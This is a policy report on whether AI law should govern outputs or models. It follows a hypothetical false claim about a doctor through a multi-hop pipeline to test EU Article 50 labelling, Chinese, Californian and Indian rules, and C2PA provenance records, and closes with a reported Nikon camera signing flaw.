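# Regulating AI outputs rather than models when outputs pass through other models, agents and people

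## What it means to regulate outputs instead of models

Output regulation attaches legal duties to what an AI system produces, at the place where people see it or act on it. Model regulation attaches duties to the AI model itself, usually before its developer releases it. The dispute between the two approaches sharpened in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to check them for dangerous capabilities before release. The governor vetoed the bill, but American state lawmakers went on to introduce more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators.

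Output regulation is easiest to picture when one person asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer. But many outputs go through more steps. A second model may rewrite the text, a program may post it, an editor may cut it, and a platform may show it to people who don't know how it was produced. It is much less clear that rules on outputs still work after these steps.

### Models, systems and outputs

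A model is a mathematical function made up of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short piece of code that combines them with an input to calculate an output. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 to show how little weights do on their own. A system connects a model to inputs and lets the results influence something. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o was the model inside it when Howard wrote. He distinguishes release (giving others the weights and code) from deployment (running a system that uses them), and he wants the law to govern only deployment.

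An output is text, an image, audio, video or an action that an AI system produces. In EU law, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting or buying, with little human direction. An output's pipeline is the series of models, agents, people and platforms it passes through, and a hop is any step in the pipeline that copies, changes or acts on the output. The point of use is where a person or organisation sees the output or acts on it.

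A duty on a model applies regardless of how anyone later uses the model. The standard example is testing before release. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a more recent example, a US Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A law on outputs can instead require a label, meaning a notice that AI made or altered the content, as the EU AI Act does in some cases. It can also require a platform to take content down after a victim complains, as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act does for intimate images shared without consent, or make someone pay for the harm an output causes.

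The line between regulating outputs and regulating models is not always clear. California's AI Transparency Act, which LawAI lists among measures against misinformation, requires developers of generative models to make watermarking possible (a watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself). This rule is about outputs, but only the people who build the system can carry it out. The distinction still matters in practice. A draft federal bill covered in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would displace state laws on AI development for three years, and under a law of that type a court might well have to decide whether a watermarking duty regulates AI development or outputs.

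### The case for regulating outputs and uses

Howard's central claim is that a model has no fixed behaviour for a regulator to approve. His evidence is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answers about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs followed the Chinese government's line. Other developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) for roughly 0.03% of the original training time. The resulting model, Dolphin, described mass internment and forced indoctrination where the original had called the camps a lie. A regulator who tested Qwen before release would have learned very little about Dolphin. Yet under the amendment then proposed in California, the original developer would have stayed responsible for any version fine-tuned with less than 25% of the original computation. In his earlier submission on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Howard compared a model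 to a word processor or web browser, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He asked the state to regulate uses in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, with less at stake for open-source software. Systems built to score job applicants or tenants share a set of risks, so one set of rules can cover them. Generative models write children's stories, legal briefs and computer code, and these uses share mostly technical features, such as the size of the model and the computing power behind it. Regulators like these features because they are easy to measure, but they predict harm poorly, and rules based on them turn out broad and shallow.

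Another argument starts from existing law. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) notes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and has no separate regime for making hammers. Fraud and civil rights violations are likewise illegal with or without AI. On this view, legislators should focus on training prosecutors and coordinating agencies. The firm's later *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls regulating development "a bank shot" at harm and proposes a presumption that users are liable for the outputs they prompt. A developer would lose that protection where it is clearly responsible, for instance if it designed the product for wrongdoing.

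Perault also argues that compliance work overwhelms startups while large companies hand it to their lawyers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and so gains when developers have fewer duties. The firm replies that its funds run for 10 to 20 years and that a market built on unsafe products would ruin them too. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but Perault's argument has a separate weakness, because model rules can exempt small firms. The two main state laws on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to large frontier developers. Howard would answer that small developers build on large models that others release, and lose out if those releases stop. Output regulation also imposes burdens. LawAI notes that when the law applies only after harm occurs, the victim bears the loss first and then has to seek compensation, which favors people with lawyers. Andreessen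 Horowitz itself wants some rules for models. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, puts the punishment of harmful uses first among nine pillars and a national standard for model transparency fourth.

Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, said in an interview for *Before lawmakers regulate AI, they must define it* (Cheng, 2023) that since people worry about outcomes, the law should address outcomes and leave aside what goes into the algorithm. His example was a hiring tool that discriminates against a candidate. He had used almost the same example before Congress that March, where it raised the harder question of who should take the blame. In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he asked whether it should be the employer, the company that sold the tool, the curator of the data, or the developer of the underlying large model. Everyone in the chain might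 fulfil their duty of care and the system might still fail. He warned that policies that overlook this complexity "seem destined for failure". The two positions are compatible only if a rule on outcomes also specifies who is to blame for a bad one.

### The case against

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, rejects regulating outputs altogether. He argues that policy should instead target inputs, meaning the companies that build models and the control of data and computing power. He groups liability with other rules that assess AI by its effects, calls them product regulation, and finds three faults in them. First, they provide no way to trade harms against benefits, although the same capability can make a model useful to both students and criminals. Second, they assume that a user directs the tool, which is less true of agents. Third, they miss effects that build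 up across many products, as may have happened with smartphones and teenagers' mental health. He adds that they do nothing about a dangerous model that a company runs only internally.

The point about internal use is a strong objection to any rule that applies only once an output reaches the public. It is a weaker objection to Howard's position, because he counts internal deployment as deployment and would regulate it. Leicht acknowledges that under his own position, policymakers would have to tolerate some preventable harm in the near future, including some scams and easier crimes. A false accusation against one private person is a harm of about that size, and input rules would do very little for that person.

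A further objection is that rules based on use or risk often cover far more ground than rules aimed at a technology, as Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2024. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, because somebody then has to check what everyone does with the technology. The policy writer Dean Ball quoted and disputed both men in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), which separates rules on models, rules on particular uses of AI, and rules on conduct, which apply whatever tool a person used. Ball grants that use-based rules spread too far. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety purposes. On the day Ball wrote, OpenAI had shown GPT-4o guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. He asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European classrooms, even though a teacher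 may freely read a pupil's face. He proposes regulating conduct instead. A commenter on the essay, evidently Hammond, replied that conduct rules would be better than the EU's approach, but that they still cover more ground than a threshold of computing power and are irrelevant when the aim is to pick out the few laboratories that need oversight.

Ball's distinction matters a great deal for outputs that pass through other models, agents and people. A labelling duty applies only to content that AI made, so somebody has to establish that AI made it. Defamation law is origin-neutral, meaning that it applies whether or not AI made the content, so it can be applied without establishing this. People who say they want to regulate outputs may mean either kind of rule.

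### Safety in context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument for moving attention away from models. An email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that she must open a link. The email is phishing if the link leads to a page that steals passwords, but ordinary if it leads to the project. A model asked to write the email does not see the page, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add a misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones.

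They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use the outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The conclusion has exceptions for content that is wrong in any setting, such as sexual images of children. They first counted intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that consent is not visible to the model. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the claim as a general rule, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the disagreement is mostly about how many cases belong at each level. The premise that a model lacks context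 is also weaker for agents, because a system that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has most of the context.

The same argument counts against judging an output on its own. A regulator who reads only the phishing email has no more context than the model had, and cannot tell it from the honest version either. Scanners do better because they check things outside the text, such as where the link goes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports judging outputs in context at the point of use, but not a list of forbidden sentences or pictures. Pipelines make this harder because context accumulates along the way while information about the origin is lost, so the last person to handle a text knows best what it is for but may have no idea where it came from.

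### The doctor and the four tests

This report uses one example throughout. A model falsely writes that a medical board has suspended a named doctor, and adds a synthetic photograph. A second model translates and shortens the text, and an agent posts the result. A freelance journalist finds the post and includes it in an article, which a platform shows to readers, including some of the doctor's patients. All of this can happen without anyone intending to harm her.

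Output regulation has to meet four conditions to work in a case like this: recognise, trace, judge and reach.

Recognising an output means being able to tell, at the point of use, that AI made it. The patient reading the article may not be able to tell, because it carries a journalist's name and a person has edited the prose. Any rule that applies only to AI content, including the EU's labelling duties, depends on this test, but a defamation claim against the journalist does not.

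Tracing means linking the output to whoever can correct it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, 2025) finds that AI supply chains lack the features that let people in other industries identify a failure, isolate it and fix it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) explain part of the reason by representing the chain as a directed graph, where each node is a model or dataset and each arrow is an operation that makes one from another. A chain is non-modular when two different sets of operations could have produced a final component that behaves the same way, so inspecting that component can't show which set was used. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks. A company may also be able to see only a limited number of steps back in the chain. In one of their case studies, explanations of an AI decision became less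 faithful as the chain grew longer and wider.

Their graphs describe how products are made, whereas the doctor's problem begins after a product has had its effect, but both difficulties still apply. Many originals could have produced the same short translated paragraph. The journalist knows about the post, but perhaps nothing before it. If she corrects her article, the post stays up, and the first model may well repeat the claim to the next person who asks about the doctor.

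The judge test is whether the harm is visible in the output itself. It is visible in sexual images of children. The sentence about the doctor is plausible, and a reader would have to check the medical board's records to discover that it is false. The photograph might be an ordinary portrait that does damage because of the words beside it. Legislators who define harmful content by its appearance also risk restricting harmless content. LawAI reports that federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could chill parody and satire.

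Reach is about whom the rule binds and whether that person can prevent a repeat. Under tort law's least-cost avoider principle, liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. LawAI applies the principle to medical misinformation and finds four candidates (the developer, the deployer, the platform and the user who believed it), with no agreement about which comes first. Some potential defendants are also anonymous or abroad. Andreessen Horowitz's presumption that users answer for what they prompt does not help the doctor much. The person who prompted the first model may have asked an innocent question and received a made-up answer, the person who prompted the second wanted a translation, and the journalist who published the claim prompted neither. She is the easiest to sue, but a judgment against her would make her more careful without changing the model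 that made up the story.

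## Who must mark and label content at each step

The EU's main rules on AI outputs are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers must add a machine-readable mark to the content, and deployers must label some of it. Both duties depend on what a person does with an AI system. Someone who only receives AI content and passes it on has no duties under Article 50. In the doctor's case, this can apply to both the journalist and the platform, who bring the story to most of its readers.

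### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and providers may take costs and the state of the art into account. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark without a means of detecting it does not satisfy the duty.

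Article 50(4) requires a deployer who makes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, so a realistic portrait of a person who could plausibly exist counts as a deepfake. A deployer must also disclose AI text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception doesn't apply to deepfakes, although plainly artistic or satirical works may carry a more discreet label. The provider's hidden mark can't replace the label, because readers don't see it.

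These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (iMagazine, 2026) reported that this duty took effect that day, along with a ban on intimate deepfakes. Deployers got no extension. Content from before August does not need to be marked or labelled retroactively, except that a text a system wrote in July needs a label if a deployer publishes it in September. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, along with the EU's AI Office for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the doctor, may complain to these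 authorities.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter in practice, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes them as the primary reference for national authorities. Their status was unsettled for a while, though Article 50 itself applied throughout. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready, and the guidelines were to apply only from then. The translations are now on the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, so formal adoption had probably taken place by that date.

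### Marks that machines can read

The Act does not prescribe a marking method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out how providers and deployers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the law in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that signed.

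Signatories commit to two layers of marking, because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. One layer is signed metadata, which records in the file that AI generated or altered the content and reveals later tampering. The other is a watermark, which can remain after someone removes the metadata. Images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF need both.

Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, has no file to hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs no watermark either. The drafters chose this limit because current methods can't mark shorter text with even basic reliability, and they expect to lower it as methods improve.

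The marks have to survive ordinary handling, which Bontcheva and colleagues say includes compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation and changes of file format. For text they add word substitution, inserted characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles", which presumably means translating a text into another language and back. They also include cases where content leaves digital form, as when somebody prints and scans a page or films a screen. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate removal and forgery.

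These demands apply only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code calls for low error rates without giving a figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice. A provider whose text watermark disappears after one paraphrase may therefore still comply if no established method would have done better.

Under a separate commitment, when content with metadata marks from other companies enters a signatory's system, the signatory must make best efforts to keep those marks in the output, provided that this is feasible and the marks follow an open standard. It must also forbid its users to remove or tamper with metadata, although for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. The drafters concede that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". The commitment does not cover another company's watermark,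 which the signatory's system may be unable to detect. Signatories may not offer tools whose purpose is to get around the marks, but a translation or rewriting tool has a different purpose, even if it has the same effect.

Watermark detectors generally work for only one watermark, so a reader with a suspicious picture might have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier by adopting a standard way to send queries to the right detectors, putting an openly readable signpost in the content that points to the right one, building a shared detector, or finding a comparable solution. Some consolidation is already under way. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Eleven Labs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google has been partnering with as it develops its watermark, SynthID, and other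 transparency tools. None of these measures will help identify content that never had a watermark.

A mark can also contain very little information. Signatories must record that AI was involved, but naming the system and the company is optional, as is logging outputs. The European Commission adds that providers need not keep a full history of the content and should not process information about its creator for marking purposes. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that Article 50 mainly helps with the recognise test and much less with tracing.

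### The doctor's case under EU rules

If somebody in the EU asks a chatbot about the doctor and receives two short paragraphs and a portrait, the provider must mark the portrait in both its metadata and its pixels. The text may well fall under the 200-token limit and carry no mark. The Commission also excludes very short outputs, such as image captions, from the marking duty, although the caption may be what harms the doctor.

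The company that made the underlying model may have no duty under Article 50, because the article applies to systems. The duty falls on the chatbot's provider. Developers who release only open-source components, such as a model without a system around it, are exempt, although the Commission encourages them to build in marking. The exemption does not cover complete open-source systems.

The person who asked the question doesn't have to label text that stays in the chat, because nobody has published it. She doesn't have to label the portrait either, even if she posts it, as long as she acts as a private individual. The Commission's examples of exempt use include generating deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. The distinction spares ordinary people from a regulation written for businesses, but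 it has little to do with harm, since a private post with a million views can hurt the doctor more than a company newsletter that has to carry a label.

The second system translates and shortens the text, and the guidelines treat these operations differently. A summary needs a mark, as does a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning. The Commission lists translation as an example of standard editing and minor alteration, which need no mark. If the second system only translated the text, the output would be marked only if the first provider's watermark survived translation. The commitment to preserve metadata would not help, since text pasted from a web page or a chat has none.

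Another exclusion covers outputs that pass only between machines and are not exposed to people. Combined with the exclusion for translation, it could mean that nobody marks the text when one model writes a draft that no person sees and another company's model only translates it. A regulator might answer that the whole pipeline is one system. The Commission takes a similar approach to film, game and advertising production, excluding intermediate material but requiring a mark on the final output. That approach is easier to apply when one company runs every stage. Other exclusions, such as those for source code, internal technical documents in industry and game scenes that nobody records, do not affect the doctor.

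The agent then posts the result. Article 50(2) does not require a mark on the agent's reasoning steps, web requests or browser actions, including the click that publishes the post. The post itself needs a mark if the agent generated or altered its content, but no new mark is needed if the agent only reposts existing text. Under Article 50(1), providers must also design agents to reveal that they are AI when they deal directly with people. The Commission wants agents to reveal whom they act for as well, and it counts bots on social networks among the systems covered. If somebody copies the text of a bot's post, a notice on the bot's account is not copied with it.

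If a company runs the agent, it is a deployer and must label the portrait. It probably has to label the text too, because the Commission counts public health and consumer safety as matters of public interest. Under the Code, the label shows the letters "AI", for example in the corner of an image or near a headline. The Commission also expects deployers in long distribution chains to take proportionate measures, such as contracts with distributors, to keep their labels visible. An advertiser can arrange this with a broadcaster, but the agent's operator has no contract with a journalist who happens to find the post.

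The journalist is not a deployer if she only quotes the post and reprints the picture, since she had no authority over the systems that made them. The Commission encourages professionals in her position to inform readers, and press ethics or other laws may require it. If she uses a chatbot to rewrite the passage, she becomes a deployer, or the outlet does if she works under its control. The article can still appear without a label if it meets the editorial exception, which the Commission reads strictly. A person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking or cursory approval is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantively rewrites the text after sign-off.

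A reviewer who met this standard would check with the medical board and find that the claim is false. The exception therefore makes sense in principle, because someone has checked the text's accuracy even though readers get no notice of its origin. But it will be hard to police, because Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories outside the media to have a review policy, but not to document the review of each text. An authority may therefore struggle to show that nobody checked a particular article. The doctor may benefit more from a related requirement to publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, since she can then ask them for a correction.

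A platform that only carries other people's content has no obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act, although the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act does require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce systemic risks. One measure they can use is to prominently mark deceptive images, audio and video, but not text. This measure applies to fakes made with any tool, so a platform can use it without proving that AI was involved.

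The patient sees an article without a label. She can upload the portrait to a detector, which providers must generally offer free of charge. But the Commission interprets "first exposure" to a machine-readable mark as the moment a person decides to check, so she learns nothing unless she is already suspicious. For free-form text, signatories may limit the detector to verified experts, such as journalists and fact-checkers, because the results can mislead. An ordinary patient probably doesn't qualify. Even a positive result would show only that AI was involved. The drafters of the Code state that labels are not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy, and the Commission adds that a label has no bearing on whether content is legal, so the judge test is left to other laws.

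### Companies outside the EU

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Read literally, it could cover almost any AI company in the world, because anyone can bring an output into the EU. The European Commission interprets it much more narrowly. If a provider does not offer its system in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use further down the pipeline does not by itself trigger the duties. Foreign deployers must comply if they foresee that their content will reach the EU, and posting a deepfake on the open internet counts as foreseeing it. They do not have to comply if the content arrives through channels they could neither foresee nor control.

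Suppose the first model belongs to a Brazilian company with customers only in Brazil, and the second translates its answer into French for somebody else. The Brazilian company probably doesn't have to mark the answer. But a Brazilian firm that runs the agent and posts the portrait on a public site must label it. This limit is reasonable, because nobody can follow the laws of every place their output might end up. However, the Act is then most likely to apply to whoever published the story, while the provider whose system generated it may fall outside its scope. The Commission does leave authorities free to treat the output itself as non-compliant.

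### China, California and India

China, California and India all give duties to platforms. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies that generate content to add visible labels where it could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the company's name or code and a content number. Platforms then check what users upload. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform tells readers that AI made the content. If it doesn't, but the uploader says AI was involved, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata label or declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected AI material.

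The Chinese scheme suits a pipeline better than Article 50 does, because it allows for missing marks and reduced certainty. The portrait would count as confirmed AI content if its metadata survived. The journalist's article would be suspected at most, and only if the platform could detect AI in prose that a person had edited. However, people who write everything themselves may also come under suspicion. The Measures also do more to support tracing. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

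California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, audio and video, but not text, from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Hidden disclosures must, as far as feasible, name the provider, the system and its version, and include the time and a unique identifier. A later law, AB 853, postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a common standard, show it to users and not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to record provenance when they take a picture. SB 942 also requires providers that license their systems to make licensees preserve the disclosure function. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, a sanction that the EU's Code does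 not include.

India's amended rules for internet intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic synthetic audio and visual content but, like California's law, leave out text. Services that generate such content must label it and embed permanent metadata or a similar record where feasible. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to verify the answer and label the content accordingly. A company that knowingly fails to act risks losing its legal protection for what users post. The Indian approach covers private individuals, whom the EU exempts, but it relies heavily on their honesty. A journalist who doesn't know the portrait is synthetic would say in good faith that it isn't.

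Most of these rules are too new to judge by their enforcement. China has had the most time to enforce its rules, and in February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced penalties against thousands of accounts for posting AI content without labels. The EU's marking duty began to apply to existing systems only in December 2026, and California's platform duties have not yet begun. The table applies the rules to the doctor's case.

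| Hop | Duty in the EU | Where the EU duty lapses | Duty elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | The provider marks the text and portrait and offers a detector. | Text under 200 tokens (under the Code), captions, open-source components | China covers text and images. California and India cover only the portrait. |
| Person who prompts it | A professional labels deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest. | Private individuals, text that stays in a chat | In China, users declare AI content when they post it. In India, they declare synthetic audio and visual content on large platforms. |
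| Second model | The provider marks a summary. Code signatories also try to keep existing metadata. | Plain translation, free-form text without metadata | China's rules forbid malicious removal of labels. |
| Agent | The provider marks content the agent generates and makes it disclose that it is AI. A professional operator labels the post. | Reasoning steps, browser actions, reposts, private operators | No separate duty for agents in the three sets of rules. Those on generated content and uploads may apply. |
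| Journalist and outlet | They label deepfakes and public-interest text that they make with AI. | Material they only quote or reprint, text with human review and editorial responsibility | The duties to declare content in China and India apply when they upload it. |
| Platform | None under Article 50. Very large platforms must reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. | Platforms that only carry content | China's platforms check and sort content. India's large platforms verify declarations. California's must show provenance data from 2027. |

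## Signed metadata that records where content came from

Signed metadata is one of the two layers of marking in the EU's Code of Practice. The leading standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA records are known publicly as Content Credentials. *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), published by C2PA, gives 2.4 as the current version and lists support for common image, video and audio formats, PDFs and Office documents. The standard is voluntary, but the marking laws in the EU and California give companies a reason to adopt it.

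One of the doctor's patients could learn from such a record that AI made the portrait and which company's system was used. That would meet much of what the recognise and trace tests require, provided the record is still there when she looks.

### How a tool makes a record

Suppose an image generator has just finished a picture. It calculates a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It also writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One must record whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one. If a generative model created the content, the tool adds a standard code for AI-generated media. Other assertions can record the tool's name and the time, or hold a thumbnail.

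The tool then lists the assertions, including the hash, in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the claim and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate links the key to a company or product. C2PA (2025) preferred proven technology to new inventions here, and its certificates follow the X.509 standard, which secure websites also use. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the tool embeds in the file or stores online.

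A later tool adds its own manifest and cites the earlier file as an ingredient. An ingredient can be the parent of the new file, a component of it (such as a clip in a longer video), or an input to a generative model (such as a prompt or a starting image). In C2PA's example, a newspaper's photo desk opens a photojournalist's picture, crops it and darkens the edges. The new manifest lists the original as the parent and records both edits.

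A validator, the software that reads the record, checks the signature and compares the hash with the file. It also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA Trust List. If all three checks pass, the result is "trusted". If the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list, the result is only "valid". Companies can get their products onto a public list of conforming products by passing an assessment that C2PA launched in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and there was a queue. Other companies can still use the standard and vouch for themselves.

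### The doctor's portrait

The chatbot's provider signs the portrait when its system generates it. Anyone who uploads the original file to a free checking site sees a trusted record with the provider's name, the tool, the time and a statement that AI generated the image.

Someone then crops the portrait in an editor that supports the standard. The validator now shows the crop, names the editor's maker as the latest signer, and lists the chatbot's record as the history of the parent image. It can check only the newest manifest's hash against the file, because the crop removed some of the original pixels. For the earlier step, it has to rely on the check the editor made when it opened the portrait. An editor that doesn't support the standard might drop the old manifest, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches the file.

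The agent posts the cropped portrait on a social media site. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt metadata, for instance when they copy an image at a different resolution. Some platforms display Content Credentials, and a platform that signed its own copy could continue the chain. On a site that does neither, the validator finds no Content Credentials.

The journalist takes a screenshot of the post. Even if the platform kept the record, the screenshot is a new file without any history, so the validator finds no record, as it would for a photo from an old phone.

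Her newspaper might sign the pictures it publishes. C2PA lets publishers add records to existing media, so the newspaper could attach a manifest that correctly names it as the publisher but doesn't mention AI. The patient would then see a trusted newspaper's signature on a synthetic portrait, even though nobody had lied. This is arguably worse than seeing no record.

The accusation is text, which loses its record even more easily. C2PA extended the standard to plain text documents in version 2.3, so a text file can now have a manifest, but the hash covers the text as it stood when the tool signed it. If a person copies one sentence into a post, the post has either no record or one that no longer matches. A translation is a new text, so the second model would have to write its own manifest and cite the original as an ingredient, which it can do only if it received the original with its record.

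### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record, and that neither the record nor the content has changed since. The signer is usually a company or a product, so the signature on the portrait identifies the chatbot's provider, not the person who typed the prompt.

The signature does not prove that the picture is truthful. The coalition's specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, provides only for checking that the assertions are well formed, untampered with and linked to the file, not for judging whether provenance data is good or bad. Researchers at Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, also write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) that validated provenance is "not proof that the content is true" and that readers should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

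A valid signature doesn't prove that the history is complete. C2PA advises tools to write a manifest only at significant moments, such as when a user exports a file, because signing takes time and a long chain is harder to check. A later tool may redact assertions if it declares the redaction. A publisher may also replace the whole history with its own details, which C2PA discourages in general but accepts in some cases. This flexibility can protect a photographer who works in a dangerous place, but it also gives a dishonest publisher a respectable excuse for leaving the history out. People can also paste AI-generated pixels into a picture with a tool that doesn't detect where they came from.

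### How often a record survives

Suppose the portrait passes through five hops and each keeps the record with probability 0.8, regardless of what the others do. The record survives all five with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

About two in three copies would therefore arrive without a record, even though each hop keeps the record four times out of five. The 0.8 figure is assumed rather than measured, but the calculation shows that each hop in a long pipeline has to be very reliable. For a record to have a 50% chance of surviving five hops, each hop would have to keep it about 87% of the time. For a 90% chance, each would have to keep it about 98% of the time.

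One bad hop can also outweigh several good ones. If four hops each keep the record 95% of the time and a fifth keeps it 10% of the time, the average is 78%, but the record survives all five in only about 8% of cases. A law that improves the average tool may therefore achieve little if one popular platform still strips metadata. The 8% figure assumes that the hops are independent, which they aren't in practice. A newspaper that tests its whole workflow from camera to website, as C2PA recommends, could keep nearly every record, but nobody can test the doctor's pipeline this way because its operators have no dealings with each other.

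A missing record is therefore very weak evidence about where a picture came from. C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. That is reasonable for a newsroom that expects signed photographs from its own staff, but if the general public followed this advice, they would doubt most real pictures, because most cameras and phones in use don't sign their pictures. Young and colleagues worry about this too, particularly for people who film human rights abuses without access to the right equipment.

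### A camera that signed a fake

False records can do more damage than lost ones because people have a reason to believe them. In August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera along with an authenticity service, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work has to be trustworthy. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The camera would accept a shot from another Z6III that had no signing function, then sign the combined picture as its own.

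Horshack's first demonstration used a photo of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. He had not broken any encryption, so the false record carried a genuine signature.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. The company then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

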